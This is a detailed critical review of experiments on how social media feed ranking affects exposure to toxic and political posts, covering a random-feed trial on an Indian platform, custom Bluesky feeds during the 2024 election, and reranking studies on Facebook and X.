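Economists usually trust what people do more than what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people sometimes give the answer they think a researcher wants. Platforms can also survey each user only occasionally, so a feed ranked by stated preference would rely mostly on guesses about how users would answer.

Asking users for more detail about what they want does not always produce a feed they prefer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews drew out new preferences that users approved, but users did not prefer the resulting feeds to a baseline. The interviews showed what people wanted but not which preferences mattered most to them. The result is only weak evidence for ranking by engagement, because the baseline also seems to have used preferences that people had written down themselves.

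The case for using stated preferences is that reactions are ambiguous. People may reply to a post because they are grateful or furious, and a system that predicts replies will show more posts like it either way. Asking users can resolve the ambiguity. Michael Bernstein, the values study's senior author, argues in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people's values "should be just as informative to the platforms as engagement".

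Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that adding survey answers to the ranking of Facebook's short videos increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports large platform experiments in which a survey-based score improved engagement and retention and reduced low-quality content. Companies have little reason to launch or publicize a survey-based ranking that drives people away, so these successes probably overstate how often giving users what they say they want also increases engagement.

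Users' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Facebook asked users how well a video matched their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Someone who follows politics closely could give an infuriating video the highest rating on that question and still say "no" when asked if they want to see more like it.

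Ranking by users' general values may produce yet another feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set a weight for each of Schwartz's values and reordered their feeds to match. The new order had an average rank correlation of only 0.06 with the engagement-based one. The choice of goal makes a large difference, but this correlation does not show that the new feeds were better, because a random order would also have a correlation of about zero.

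The argument for giving stated preferences more weight is strongest for political posts, where Milli and colleagues found that the engagement ranking did worse than chronological order. It is a much weaker argument for ignoring reactions, which Milli and colleagues do not recommend. Likes and reposts matched people's values reasonably well in Epstein and colleagues' data, so a platform might reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight, without asking users what they want.

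Neither change would necessarily make feeds less partisan. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds aligned with people's values could become echo chambers, though he speculated that many people care about seeing diverse content. Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues were happy to keep attacks on their opponents in their feeds. To show fewer of these attacks, a platform would have to make that a separate goal, as the researchers did when they used hostility to break ties.

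## An Indian platform: random posts instead of ranked ones

If some users want hostile posts, removing ranking may only make those posts harder to find. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested this by giving a random feed to 2 million of an Indian platform's roughly 200 million monthly users. Over the first month, these users saw 27% fewer toxic posts than users with the ranked feed. About half of the difference came from using the platform less and half from seeing a different mix of posts.

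Users also shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they did see. Kalra concludes that tastes matter more than the algorithm, and that blanket regulation of algorithms may achieve less than its supporters hope. The exposure figures come from a very large randomized experiment, but the conclusion about tastes is less certain because it relies on a model that assumes tastes are fixed.

### A platform where few people follow anyone

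Kalra calls the platform TipTop to hide its identity. It resembles TikTok and gained many users after India banned TikTok in 2020. People mostly browse a "trending" feed of images, text and videos by influencers. Much of what they see is greetings and devotional posts, which they often share with friends and relatives on WhatsApp.

TipTop users rarely follow one another, so a chronological feed of followed accounts would be nearly empty. If the platform instead listed every post in a user's language, newest first, the top of the list would depend on the moment someone opened the app, because users post about 2 million times a day in Hindi, or 23 times a second.

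A random feed also suits Kalra's question better than a chronological one, which on Facebook or X still reflects the friends and accounts users chose. Random delivery breaks most of the link between what people liked in the past and what they see now, so it shows more clearly how they behave when the supply of posts changes.

### How random the feed was

*Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), the plan for the experiment, describes the two steps TipTop normally uses to build a feed. Each day the system scores about 2 million posts in the user's language, using traits such as age and gender, and keeps 10,000 candidates. It then takes the best 100 and orders them by how the user has reacted to similar posts. The plan was to skip both steps and draw posts uniformly at random from all 2 million.

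TipTop's ranking system describes each user with a list of numbers, which represent tastes for hidden features of posts, and looks for posts that match. For people in the random group, the engineers replaced this list every day with random numbers close to the average user's. The system still matched posts to a profile, but it was the profile of an invented user with fairly typical tastes.

View counts suggest that the random feed was far from a uniform draw. Its posts had about 101,000 views on average, compared with 242,000 in the ranked feed. But if all of the roughly 90 million Hindi users saw 250 posts a month, and the pool gained 2 million posts a day, the average post would get fewer than 400 views. The random feed therefore probably still favoured widely seen posts, so treating it as neutral could be misleading.

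The random feed also partly reflected users' earlier tastes. Toxic posts made up 6.1% of the feed for people who had previously seen the smallest share of them, and 7.8% for those who had seen the largest. A fully random feed would have given both groups the same share. Perhaps some parts of the app stayed personalized, or perhaps the views TipTop recorded depended on which posts people stopped to look at.

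### The users and the first month

The experiment randomly assigned 2 million users (1% of the total) to a feed of random posts and 6 million to a control group that kept the ranked feed. It ran from February 10, 2023 to the end of the year. Users had agreed to such tests in the platform's terms of service but did not know they were taking part. This avoids the main weakness of the Meta study's sample, which consisted of volunteers.

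Kalra analysed only the first month, and only Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. That left 231,814 people, about 3% of the 8 million, of whom 63,041 had the random feed. About 70% were men.

### What counted as toxic

Kalra extracted the text from about 20 million Hindi posts and scored it with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. Scores run from 0 to 1, and Kalra counted posts above 0.2 as toxic. This low cut-off catches more hateful posts but also flags many harmless ones.

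Two Hindi readers labelled a random set of posts to check Perspective's accuracy. At the 0.2 cut-off, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.39, where a perfect tool would score 1. F1 combines the fraction of hateful posts that a tool finds with the fraction of flagged posts that are hateful. If Perspective found 80% of the hateful posts, for example, a score of 0.39 would mean that only about one in four of the posts it flagged was hateful.

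In Kalra's own examples, Perspective flagged a post that mocked a "procession of thieves" in the state of Bihar but not one declaring that people who stay silent while others attack their religion are already dead. Kalra's main concern is hatred of India's Muslim minority, so she repeated the analysis on political posts alone and again found the largest fall among users with the strongest interest in toxic posts. But the 27% figure covers a broad class of rude or aggressive posts, many of which were probably not hate speech.

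### Splitting the 27%

In the month after the switch, the average user saw 247 posts with the ranked feed, 18.8 of them toxic. With the random feed the average was 211 posts, 13.8 of them toxic. The number of posts fell by 14.4%, and the toxic share of all posts fell from 7.6% to 6.5%, also a drop of 14.4%. Multiplying what remains after each change gives the total:

0.856 × 0.856 ≈ 0.733

So toxic views fell by about 27%, with less use and a different mix contributing equally. In the online abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra instead attributes the fall "mainly" to lower use by people with more interest in toxic posts. The results for separate groups do not support this. Kalra divided users into five groups by the toxic share of their earlier feeds:

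| Earlier exposure | Toxic posts seen, ranked feed | Toxic posts seen, random feed | Change in all posts seen | Change in toxic posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.6 | 12.9 | +0.5% | +3% |
| Second | 15.0 | 15.8 | −6% | −9% |
| Middle | 21.2 | 16.2 | −17% | −16% |
| Fourth | 28.0 | 18.8 | −14% | −27% |
| Highest | 37.6 | 19.0 | −23% | −34% |

In the highest group, the number of posts seen fell by 23% and the toxic share by 34%, so the change in mix mattered more than the drop in use. Part of the change in the overall mix comes from these heavy viewers using TipTop less, but calculating the split between use and mix within each group removes most of that effect. If the groups are equal in size, lower use explains between 46% and 60% of the total fall, depending on which change is calculated first. Lower use in the top two groups explains only 31% to 44%.

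Kalra may have been thinking of time, which fell much more than the number of posts. People with the random feed spent 35% less time on TipTop, about five minutes a day, with a confidence interval from roughly 20% to 50%. But they also spent less time on each post, so the fall in time overstates the fall in what they saw.

The change in mix also depends on the cut-off for toxicity. When every user counts equally, however much they read, the toxic share falls by 8.6%. With a cut-off of 0.3, which Kalra had planned to use, it falls by about 5%. At 0.4, it is instead about a tenth higher in the random feed than in the ranked one. Posts with such high scores made up only about 0.3% of what people saw, but they are the ones that most worry regulators, and Kalra's description of the results as robust to the cut-off does not hold for them.

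A company that sells advertising loses revenue when people use its platform less. Kalra estimates that a random feed for everyone would have cost TipTop about 4 million rupees ($48,000) in the first month, and that each rupee lost would spare the average user 2.5 toxic posts. The estimate of 2.5 posts seems too low by a factor of 100. If 200 million users each saw five fewer toxic posts, there would be a billion fewer views of toxic posts, or 250 for every rupee lost.

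### Sharing more of the toxic posts they saw

Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer. The average user's ratio of toxic posts shared to toxic posts seen rose 18%, from 0.040 to 0.047, and in the highest group it rose from 0.034 to 0.050. Dividing all toxic shares by all toxic views gives a smaller rise of about 10%, because this calculation gives heavy viewers more weight. But users shared 35% fewer posts of all kinds.

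Kalra reads this as users seeking out the posts that the algorithm no longer supplies. They did little of this through search, which accounted for only 0.01% of views and 0.004% of shares. Searches per post viewed rose 15%, but people viewed 14% fewer posts, so the total number of searches probably barely changed.

A simpler explanation is that people have a fairly steady need for something to share. Someone who sends one angry political post a month to a WhatsApp group may send one whether they see 38 such posts or 19. The fraction shared would then double without the person trying harder to find them. The lowest group also fits this explanation, because it saw 35% more toxic posts but did not share significantly more. The toxic posts also differed between the feeds, and those in the random feed may have been easier to share.

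How far toxic posts spread depends more on the number shared than on the fraction. In the highest group, that number fell by a third. This is a large effect for a change that removed no posts from the platform, even if it came partly from people using TipTop less.

### Moving to other platforms

At the end of the experiment, Kalra also surveyed 8,387 users, about half from each group. Users with more interest in toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms if they had the random feed, but other users did not. The p-value was 0.06, so a difference at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the feed had no effect.

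Kalra's explanation is that many platforms offer political posts, while few rivals offer greetings that people can send straight to WhatsApp. This is plausible, and it would also explain why users in the lowest group stayed even though their feeds changed a lot. But the evidence that users moved to other platforms is suggestive at best, because people reported their own time and the survey did not record whether they found toxic posts elsewhere. If they did, the fall in exposure on TipTop overstates the fall in their total exposure.

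The survey found no difference in political attitudes and could rule out changes as small as five percentage points. However, the published results cover attitudes toward wealth redistribution and affirmative action, which are poor substitutes for a direct measure of hostility toward Muslims.

### A model with fixed tastes

To predict the effects of policies that TipTop would not test, Kalra built a model of how people decide what to share. Each user has a taste p, the share of toxic posts they would choose if the feed had no influence. The feed has a toxic share q, which users take as a sign of what people like them find acceptable. The toxic share of the posts they pass on is

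s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

The parameter θ measures the feed's influence on what users pass on, from 0, where they follow only their own taste, to 1, where they copy the mix they see. Kalra estimates it at 0.16, with a confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.27. If a user's own taste is for 10% toxic posts and the toxic share of their feed falls from 10% to 5%, a θ of 0.16 means that the toxic share of what they pass on falls only to about 9%, rather than to 5% as it would with a θ of 1.

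The model also assumes that people view fewer posts as the feed moves away from their taste in either direction. A platform that maximizes views will therefore set q equal to p for everyone. Random delivery gives everyone roughly the average mix, so the people with the most unusual tastes should leave first. This prediction held for the highest group but not for the lowest, whose use did not fall.

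Kalra used the model to simulate partly random feeds for users with a strong taste for toxic posts. When 60% of the feed is random, these users share fewer toxic posts mainly because they see a less toxic mix of posts. At 80%, they share fewer mostly because they use the platform less. A regulator who wanted to reduce toxic sharing without driving users away would therefore prefer the 60% feed.

### Testing the assumptions

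Nobody can observe a user's taste, so Kalra infers it from behaviour before the experiment. This assumes that the ranked feed had already found each person's taste and had not changed it. By February 2023, the average user had been on TipTop for months. If the feed had gradually made some users fonder of toxic posts, the model would count that fondness as their own taste. Farrell and Shalizi argue more generally, in *Bias, Skew and Search Engines Suffice to Explain Online Toxicity*, that the effects of machine learning are hard to tell apart from what users already wanted.

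The experiment on X is a reason to take this seriously, since Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions only when they switched ranking on. Kalra only switched it off, so a low θ shows that sharing changes little within a month of a new feed, but it cannot show how people came to like toxic posts.

The model also requires that sharing habits would have stayed the same without the experiment. Kalra checked this in the control group, where earlier habits should predict later ones with a coefficient of 1. After correction for measurement error, the coefficient was 0.82, with a standard error of 0.09. Kalra does not consider this different from 1, but it is about two standard errors below it. Some of the feed's apparent influence may be unusually high or low values drifting back toward the average.

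The simulations of partly random feeds also assume that the ranked part stays the same. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) object in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that evaluations usually treat such changes as static, although the system keeps learning from how users respond. On TipTop, if people shared more of the toxic posts in the random part, the ranking system might learn to put more of them in the ranked part. The 60% figure is therefore a hypothesis to test in another experiment and should not guide policy yet.

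The effect of giving everyone the random feed is also uncertain, because only 1% of users had it and influencers therefore had no reason to post differently. In *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026) found on an educational platform that small trials may understate the effect of personalization at full scale. If that applied to TipTop, removing personalization for everyone could reduce use by more than 35%. This is only a possibility, because an app for learning is quite different from TipTop.

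### Doubts about blanket regulation

Kalra gives several reasons to doubt rules that would turn off personalization for everyone. Users who had seen few toxic posts would see more of them. Users who wanted toxic posts might move elsewhere, so a rule for one platform would achieve little. Those who stayed would change their sharing habits only slightly. Kalra prefers rules that cover all platforms, and would show random posts only to users with a strong interest in toxic ones. Kalra repeats the doubts about blanket rules in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), the abstract of a seminar at Oxford.

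The first reason is the strongest because it comes directly from the randomized comparison. It is an objection to random feeds specifically, since a feed without personalization could still rank toxic posts lower for everyone. The reason about other platforms has weaker evidence, and the one about habits depends on the model.

Kalra's alternative would also be hard to put into practice. A platform would have to track each user's taste for toxic posts and use that record to decide who gets a different feed. TipTop refused to single out users or posts this way because it wanted to remain politically neutral. With a classifier as inaccurate as this study's, TipTop would also have given many users the wrong feed.

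## Bluesky in 2024: three feeds built by researchers

Kalra could test only the feeds that TipTop agreed to run, and most researchers in this field depend on a company in the same way. Bluesky, a social network that looks much like Twitter, is an exception because outsiders can build feeds for it and users can switch to them. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Nature, 2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

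One feed ranked posts by engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", also ranked by engagement but limited posts from very active accounts and toxic posts about politics. The engagement-ranked feed contained far more moral outrage and politics than the chronological one, and its users thought their own side was more hostile to the other party. Their posting, liking and sharing did not detectably change.

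The results on content are strong evidence about these three feeds and weaker evidence about the feeds on X or Facebook. The result on behaviour is too imprecise to rule out fairly large changes.

### How the researchers built the feeds

Bluesky publishes every post, like and comment as it happens, in a public stream called the firehose. Brady and colleagues collected about 20 million posts from it. They removed spam, posts by bots, hate speech, explicit content and anything not in English, then built the feeds from the rest:

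| Feed | Candidate pool | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Posts from Bluesky as a whole | Newest first |
| Engagement-ranked | Posts with the most engagement in the past day and week | Predicted engagement |
| Diversified extremity | Same as the engagement-ranked feed | Predicted engagement, adjusted for political posts |

To predict engagement, the system turned the text of each popular post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content had similar numbers. It then ranked highest the popular posts whose numbers were closest to those of posts the user had liked before.

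According to the study's supplement, the researchers built the chronological feed by sampling from the stream of all public posts on Bluesky, whereas Bluesky's own default feed is limited to followed accounts. The researchers' feed closely matched the mix of posts on Bluesky as a whole, which makes it a good baseline for measuring how far ranking distorts the platform's conversation. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if a platform went back to showing people only the accounts they follow.

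The engagement-ranked feed also differed from this baseline in two ways, because it started with popular posts and then reordered them. The two ranked feeds are easier to compare because they started with the same popular posts. However, the supplement describes splitting the diversified extremity feed equally between accounts inside and outside the user's network, and doesn't mention this step for the engagement-ranked feed. If the two feeds had different shares of posts from outside the network, that could explain some of the difference in toxicity.

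### How the third feed limits extreme users

Brady and colleagues designed the diversified extremity feed around earlier findings that a small number of very partisan users write most of the toxic political posts. Ranking by engagement can make these users look more typical than they are. The feed made three adjustments, in order of priority, and applied them only to posts that a language model had labelled as political or social:

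- It lowered posts by "superposters", accounts that had posted more than five times in 24 hours. About 1% of accounts post this much. The count restarted every day, so someone who posted about the same subject daily but stayed under the limit lost nothing.
- It lowered posts that Perspective, the Google tool Kalra also used, rated as likely to be toxic.
- It raised posts that Perspective rated as constructive, meaning that they made specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect.

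The researchers tried out the second and third adjustments in a pilot, using this formula:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965T + 1.02C) / (T + C)

T is the probability that a post is toxic, and C is the probability that it is constructive. One of the researchers' examples, an insult aimed at a journalist, has T = 0.823 and C = 0.146, so the formula multiplies the logarithm of its likes by 0.973. An argument for a universal basic income, with T = 0.015 and C = 0.743, gets a multiplier of 1.019. If the argument has 1,000 likes, the insult needs about 1,380 to rank equally high. A penalty this small moves toxic posts down a little and leaves the most popular ones near the top.

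The feed limited superposters and also ranked toxic political posts lower, so any fall in toxic posts is partly a result of the design. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) quotes William Brady, who led the study, as saying that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out the influence of users. That is true only of the limit on superposters.

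A referee made a similar objection before the experiment began, according to the peer-review file that Nature published with the paper. The referee said that measuring what each feed contained seemed "almost like a manipulation check", a test of whether the researchers had built what they intended. The researchers replied that moral and emotional posts need not be toxic. Someone can apologize in shame or politely call for a protest, so a feed with fewer toxic posts might still have just as much moral and emotional language. This is a fair reason to measure moral content, but it doesn't make the drop in toxic posts any more surprising.

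The referees also objected to the feed's original name, "representative diversification". One pointed out that a truly representative feed might be the most polarizing of the three. The researchers answered that a feed can represent either all the posts on a platform, which gives heavy posters more weight, or the users, which doesn't. They were aiming for the second, but they agreed that "representative" was too strong a word and dropped it.

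### A known objective and an imitation of the real thing

Unlike in the Meta study, the researchers built the feeds themselves, so they knew what each feed was designed to do, and no company could change it partway through, as Meta did with its emergency measures in 2020. They could also publish the code and change one part of a ranking system while keeping the rest. Nature reviewed and accepted the plan before the results existed, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

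The drawback is that the engagement-ranked feed only imitates those of large platforms. When a referee asked whether it was supposed to copy existing feeds or just maximize engagement, the researchers replied that it was mainly meant to maximize engagement, although they had designed it with reference to Twitter's published code. According to the supplement, their feed relied mostly on popularity and on similarity to what the user had liked, without X's separate weights for each kind of reaction.

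It is hard to know which way this biases the results. X's heavy weight on replies probably promoted more arguments than a system built around likes would. But a simpler system lacks the penalties that X and Facebook apply to some posts, so it could amplify more hostile posts than the real ones do. Researchers who re-rank a platform's own feed inside the user's browser avoid this problem.

The experiment also had no group that kept using Bluesky as usual. A referee suggested adding one, but the researchers worried that they would not find enough participants for a fourth group. Without that group, we cannot tell whether any of the three feeds was better or worse than the one people already had.

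### More outrage, especially after the election

Over the whole period, nearly a quarter of Bluesky posts contained political language and about 6% were toxic. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably describes moral outrage. If a quarter of the posts in the chronological feed were political, a 57.3% increase would bring the share to about 39%.

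The increase roughly doubled after the election even though the ranking rules stayed the same. Posts, likes and follows on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, partly because people were leaving X, and those who joined after the start of September expressed slightly more moral outrage than earlier users. More outrage across the platform would not by itself explain the wider gap between the feeds, because it would raise outrage's share in both. The gap probably widened because users also began to favour outraged posts more when giving likes, and the engagement-ranked feed chose from the most popular posts.

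Even if a platform keeps its feed's objective and code the same, the feed may amplify outrage twice as much when users start to behave differently. An audit in a quiet month could therefore badly underestimate how much the feed amplifies outrage around an election.

At the peak, 15.8% of posts from outside people's own networks were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from inside them. Brady and colleagues conclude that platform-wide popularity did more than personalization within the user's network to amplify toxic political posts. But posts from outside the network were more toxic in all three feeds, including the chronological one, so part of the gap probably exists because people avoid following abusive accounts.

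The diversified extremity feed contained less toxic, moral, political and negative emotional content than the engagement-ranked feed, both before and after the election. It still had more intergroup, moral and emotional content than Bluesky as a whole, so on this measure the chronological feed was more representative than the diversified one. The researchers had designed the diversified feed to promote constructive posts, but it contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement-ranked feed.

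They found two likely reasons for this. About 10% of the posts that Perspective rated as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-ranked feed amplified. Superposters wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other people, on average, so limiting superposters removed some of both. Knowing a feed's exact objective was therefore not enough to predict its contents.

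### Perceived hostility and the surprise about norms

Every week, participants rated how their own party felt about the other party, from strong dislike to strong liking. People with the engagement-ranked feed perceived more dislike than people with the chronological feed, particularly after the election. These ratings measure what participants believed about others' feelings, which is different from affective polarization.

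Brady and colleagues had planned to make people's own animosity a main outcome. Two referees objected that the sample was too small, and one cited an experiment with 17,635 people that had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers moved animosity to the exploratory analyses and made perceived hostility a main outcome instead. The switch was sensible, but another referee noted that beliefs about others are easier to shift than votes or attitudes, and that participants might give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The change in perceived hostility is therefore compatible with the null results for polarization on Facebook and X.

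The engagement-ranked feed hardly changed how extreme people's views were. On a 100-point scale combining six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, extremity was 0.46 points higher with that feed before the election (95% confidence interval −0.84 to 1.77) and 0.37 points higher after it (−0.98 to 1.72). The study therefore rules out a change in extremity of more than about two points in either direction. A shift to the left or right, like the one on X, could leave this measure unchanged.

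The results on social norms went against the researchers' theory that people who saw more toxic posts would come to think others found such posts acceptable. The researchers asked participants to rate, from −50 to 50, how appropriate other people on Bluesky would consider it to post toxic political content, and compared the answers with how appropriate participants themselves considered it.

People using the engagement-ranked feed thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts, by 5.2 points before the election and 4.8 after it. According to both the supplement and Kellogg Insight, users underestimated how *acceptable* others found these posts. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean the opposite.

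Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which readers take as a sign that the community disapproves. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, ranking for engagement does not make abuse look normal, at least when readers can also see those replies.

It is less clear whether the feed made people less accurate. In one version of the analysis, people with the chronological feed overestimated others' tolerance by about 2 points, people with the engagement-ranked feed underestimated it by about 3, and people with the diversified extremity feed were almost exactly right. The first two errors are nearly the same size and differ mainly in direction.

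The benchmark is also open to question. A referee had warned that a feed might change what people themselves find acceptable, as well as their beliefs about others, and that seems to have happened. People with the engagement-ranked feed also rated toxic posts about 4 points less appropriate by their own standards. They may have judged one another's views fairly well and misjudged only those of people with other feeds.

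Everyone greatly overestimated how common such posts were. In the weeks before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic content on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points. Surprisingly, people with the engagement-ranked feed, who saw more of it, gave estimates 3.75 points lower, and so slightly closer to the truth. The supplement describes a similar result for intergroup, moral and emotional content as a loss of accuracy, but its score measures overestimation, so a lower score here means a smaller error. These differences disappeared after the election.

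Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. Compared with the engagement-ranked feed, the diversified extremity feed raised beliefs about others' tolerance by 3.4 points before the election (p = 0.027) and 3.1 points after it (p = 0.059). The researchers did not correct their main analyses for the number of tests. They argued that they had predicted the direction of each effect in advance, but a referee replied that this does not solve the problem. The referee seems right, and these two results are too weak to rely on. The effect of the engagement-ranked feed on the same question is much more convincing (p < 0.001 before the election).

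### Enjoyment and behaviour

After the election, people with the diversified extremity feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed. Brady takes this as evidence against the common assumption that less toxic feeds bore people. The result is encouraging, but Northwestern University reports the improvement only after the election and only for enjoyment of the platform overall, which the survey measured separately from enjoyment of the posts people saw.

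Brady adds that the new feed did not drive people away. This is hard to judge because participants were required to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Weekly logins did not differ detectably between the feeds, as we would expect if most people followed the instructions. On Facebook, where volunteers could log in as often or as rarely as they liked, the chronological feed did reduce use.

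Of the 1,834 people who used their assigned feed, 1,475 completed enough of the study to be included in the analysis. Dropout was 21.8% for the chronological feed, 19.7% for the engagement-ranked one and 17.2% for the diversified extremity one. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.127), but a referee noted that the chronological feed had the highest rate, which fits the result from Facebook. The researchers repeated their analyses with looser rules for excluding people and reached the same conclusions.

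The engagement-ranked feed had no significant effect on whether people engaged with toxic, moral, emotional or political posts, but the study could have missed very large effects. In response to a referee's question, the paper reported that for most types of content, the data ruled out only decreases of more than about 50% to 70% and increases of more than 100% to 175%. Such engagement was so rare that even eight weeks of data from 1,475 people provided little information.

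Some supplementary models did show differences. With the engagement-ranked feed, toxic posts made up a 1.6 percentage point smaller share of what people engaged with, and posts about social groups a slightly larger share, by 0.5 points. The toxicity result fits the finding that these users disapproved more of toxic posts, but it is the opposite of what the researchers predicted and needs replication.

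### A left-leaning platform

Bluesky's users lean left, and in 2024 many were early adopters. The most common hashtags in the two ranked feeds came from art and book communities. Most political hostility on Bluesky probably comes from the left and is aimed at opponents who mostly aren't on the platform. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that ranking showed people more posts from their political opponents, so the same objective could affect perceptions of the two parties differently there than on Bluesky.

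The diversified extremity feed may suit a one-sided platform particularly well, because it needs no posts from the other side. Brady and colleagues argue that showing people less extreme members of their own party may work better than showing them opponents, which can backfire. On a more evenly divided platform, the feed would limit the heaviest posters on both sides, but nobody has tested whether users there would enjoy it as much.

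## Keeping the ranked feed but changing what it favours

The Bluesky experiment had no group that kept the feed people already used. In four other experiments, the control group kept the platform's engagement-ranked feed, while the researchers changed what the feed favoured for the treatment groups, for example by moving hostile posts down. These experiments come closer to the choice a platform faces, because a company that gives up one default objective has to adopt another. Switching people to a chronological feed, as Meta did in 2020, tests only what happens without the old objective and the rules attached to it.

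Two of the four experiments were also part of Meta's 2020 study, and neither detectably changed political attitudes. The other two used browser extensions in 2024 to change how much hostile or constructive content people saw, and both found small changes in how people felt about the two parties. The second is much larger and ran for longer, but its evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

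### Fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months. Reshares make up an estimated quarter of the posts people see on Facebook, according to a summary by the think tank R Street. The volunteers saw substantially less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on partisan news less often.

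People whose Facebook feeds excluded reshares knew less about the news, but their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change. The researchers were unsure how far the finding about news knowledge applies to Facebook users in general. It is still a drawback, and it shows the problem with a rule that targets a format. Reshares carry both false stories and ordinary news, so removing them removes both.

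In the second experiment, with 23,377 users, Nyhan and colleagues compared the usual feed with one that demoted everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups, including posts unrelated to politics. They used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty. The like-minded share of what people saw fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose by 7 percentage points, and the share from sources on neither side rose by 10.

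People with the new feed spent about as much time on Facebook as the control group. They saw slightly less uncivil content (2.8% of posts, down from 3.2%) and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation (0.55%, down from 0.76%). They also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained, much as users of the Indian platform shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they still saw. A system that learns from reactions might therefore start to rank such posts higher again.

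None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero, and the experiment could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 s.d. The eighth estimate, 0.056 s.d., was less precise. It pointed towards a closer fit between people's ideology and their votes and views of candidates, which is the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. None of the 272 subgroup tests was significant after correction.

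One likely reason is that the change in political content was small. About 7% of the median user's feed was political, and a little over half of that came from like-minded sources. The control group saw 267 posts a day, so about ten of those would have been political posts from like-minded sources. If these fell as much as other like-minded posts did, people saw three or four fewer a day. The volunteers may have seen somewhat more politics than the median user, but most of the posts the experiment removed were probably about family news and hobbies.

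Nyhan and colleagues add that reducing like-minded content may not lower polarization as much as increasing such content would raise it. They did not test an increase, for ethical reasons. Both experiments also have the same problem as Meta's chronological-feed experiment, because the control group had Facebook's emergency feed for more than half the time.

### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; study published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues selected posts by their text instead of their source. Their browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a language model and reordered it within about three seconds, without X's help.

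The model looked for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A political post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts participants saw and 10.6% of everything they saw.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left their feeds alone for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. On the day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party from 0 to 100:

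| | Change in hostile posts seen | Warmth toward the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the two experiments support each other because their effects go in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

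Piccardi and colleagues call the two effects symmetric, which is a little odd given how different the changes in exposure were. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. Moving hostile posts down meant they saw about 15 fewer a day, while adding them meant about four more. If each post had the same effect, four extra posts would cool people's feelings by about half a degree, not the two and a half degrees measured. An effect that small is within the confidence interval, so the similar size of the two effects may be a coincidence. Or each added post may have had a stronger effect, since all the added posts took the user's side, while those moved down came from both sides.

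The extension also put short questions into the feed. In these answers, moving hostile posts down had a slightly larger effect on warmth (3.24 degrees), and people reported about 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. But in the control group each question came right after a hostile post, while in the other group that post was gone, so the answers partly measure the immediate reaction to a single post. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody knows how long the effect on warmth lasted.

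In the 2024 version of the paper, neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. With hostile posts moved down, the rate of likes was 4.15%, against 4.96% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but a platform that made this change might lose a little engagement.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that concerns about censorship had made the team careful not to remove any posts. Lowering posts in the feed differs in principle from removing them, because anyone who scrolled far enough could still find them. But when exposure falls by 91%, someone who wrote a hostile post would hardly notice the difference.

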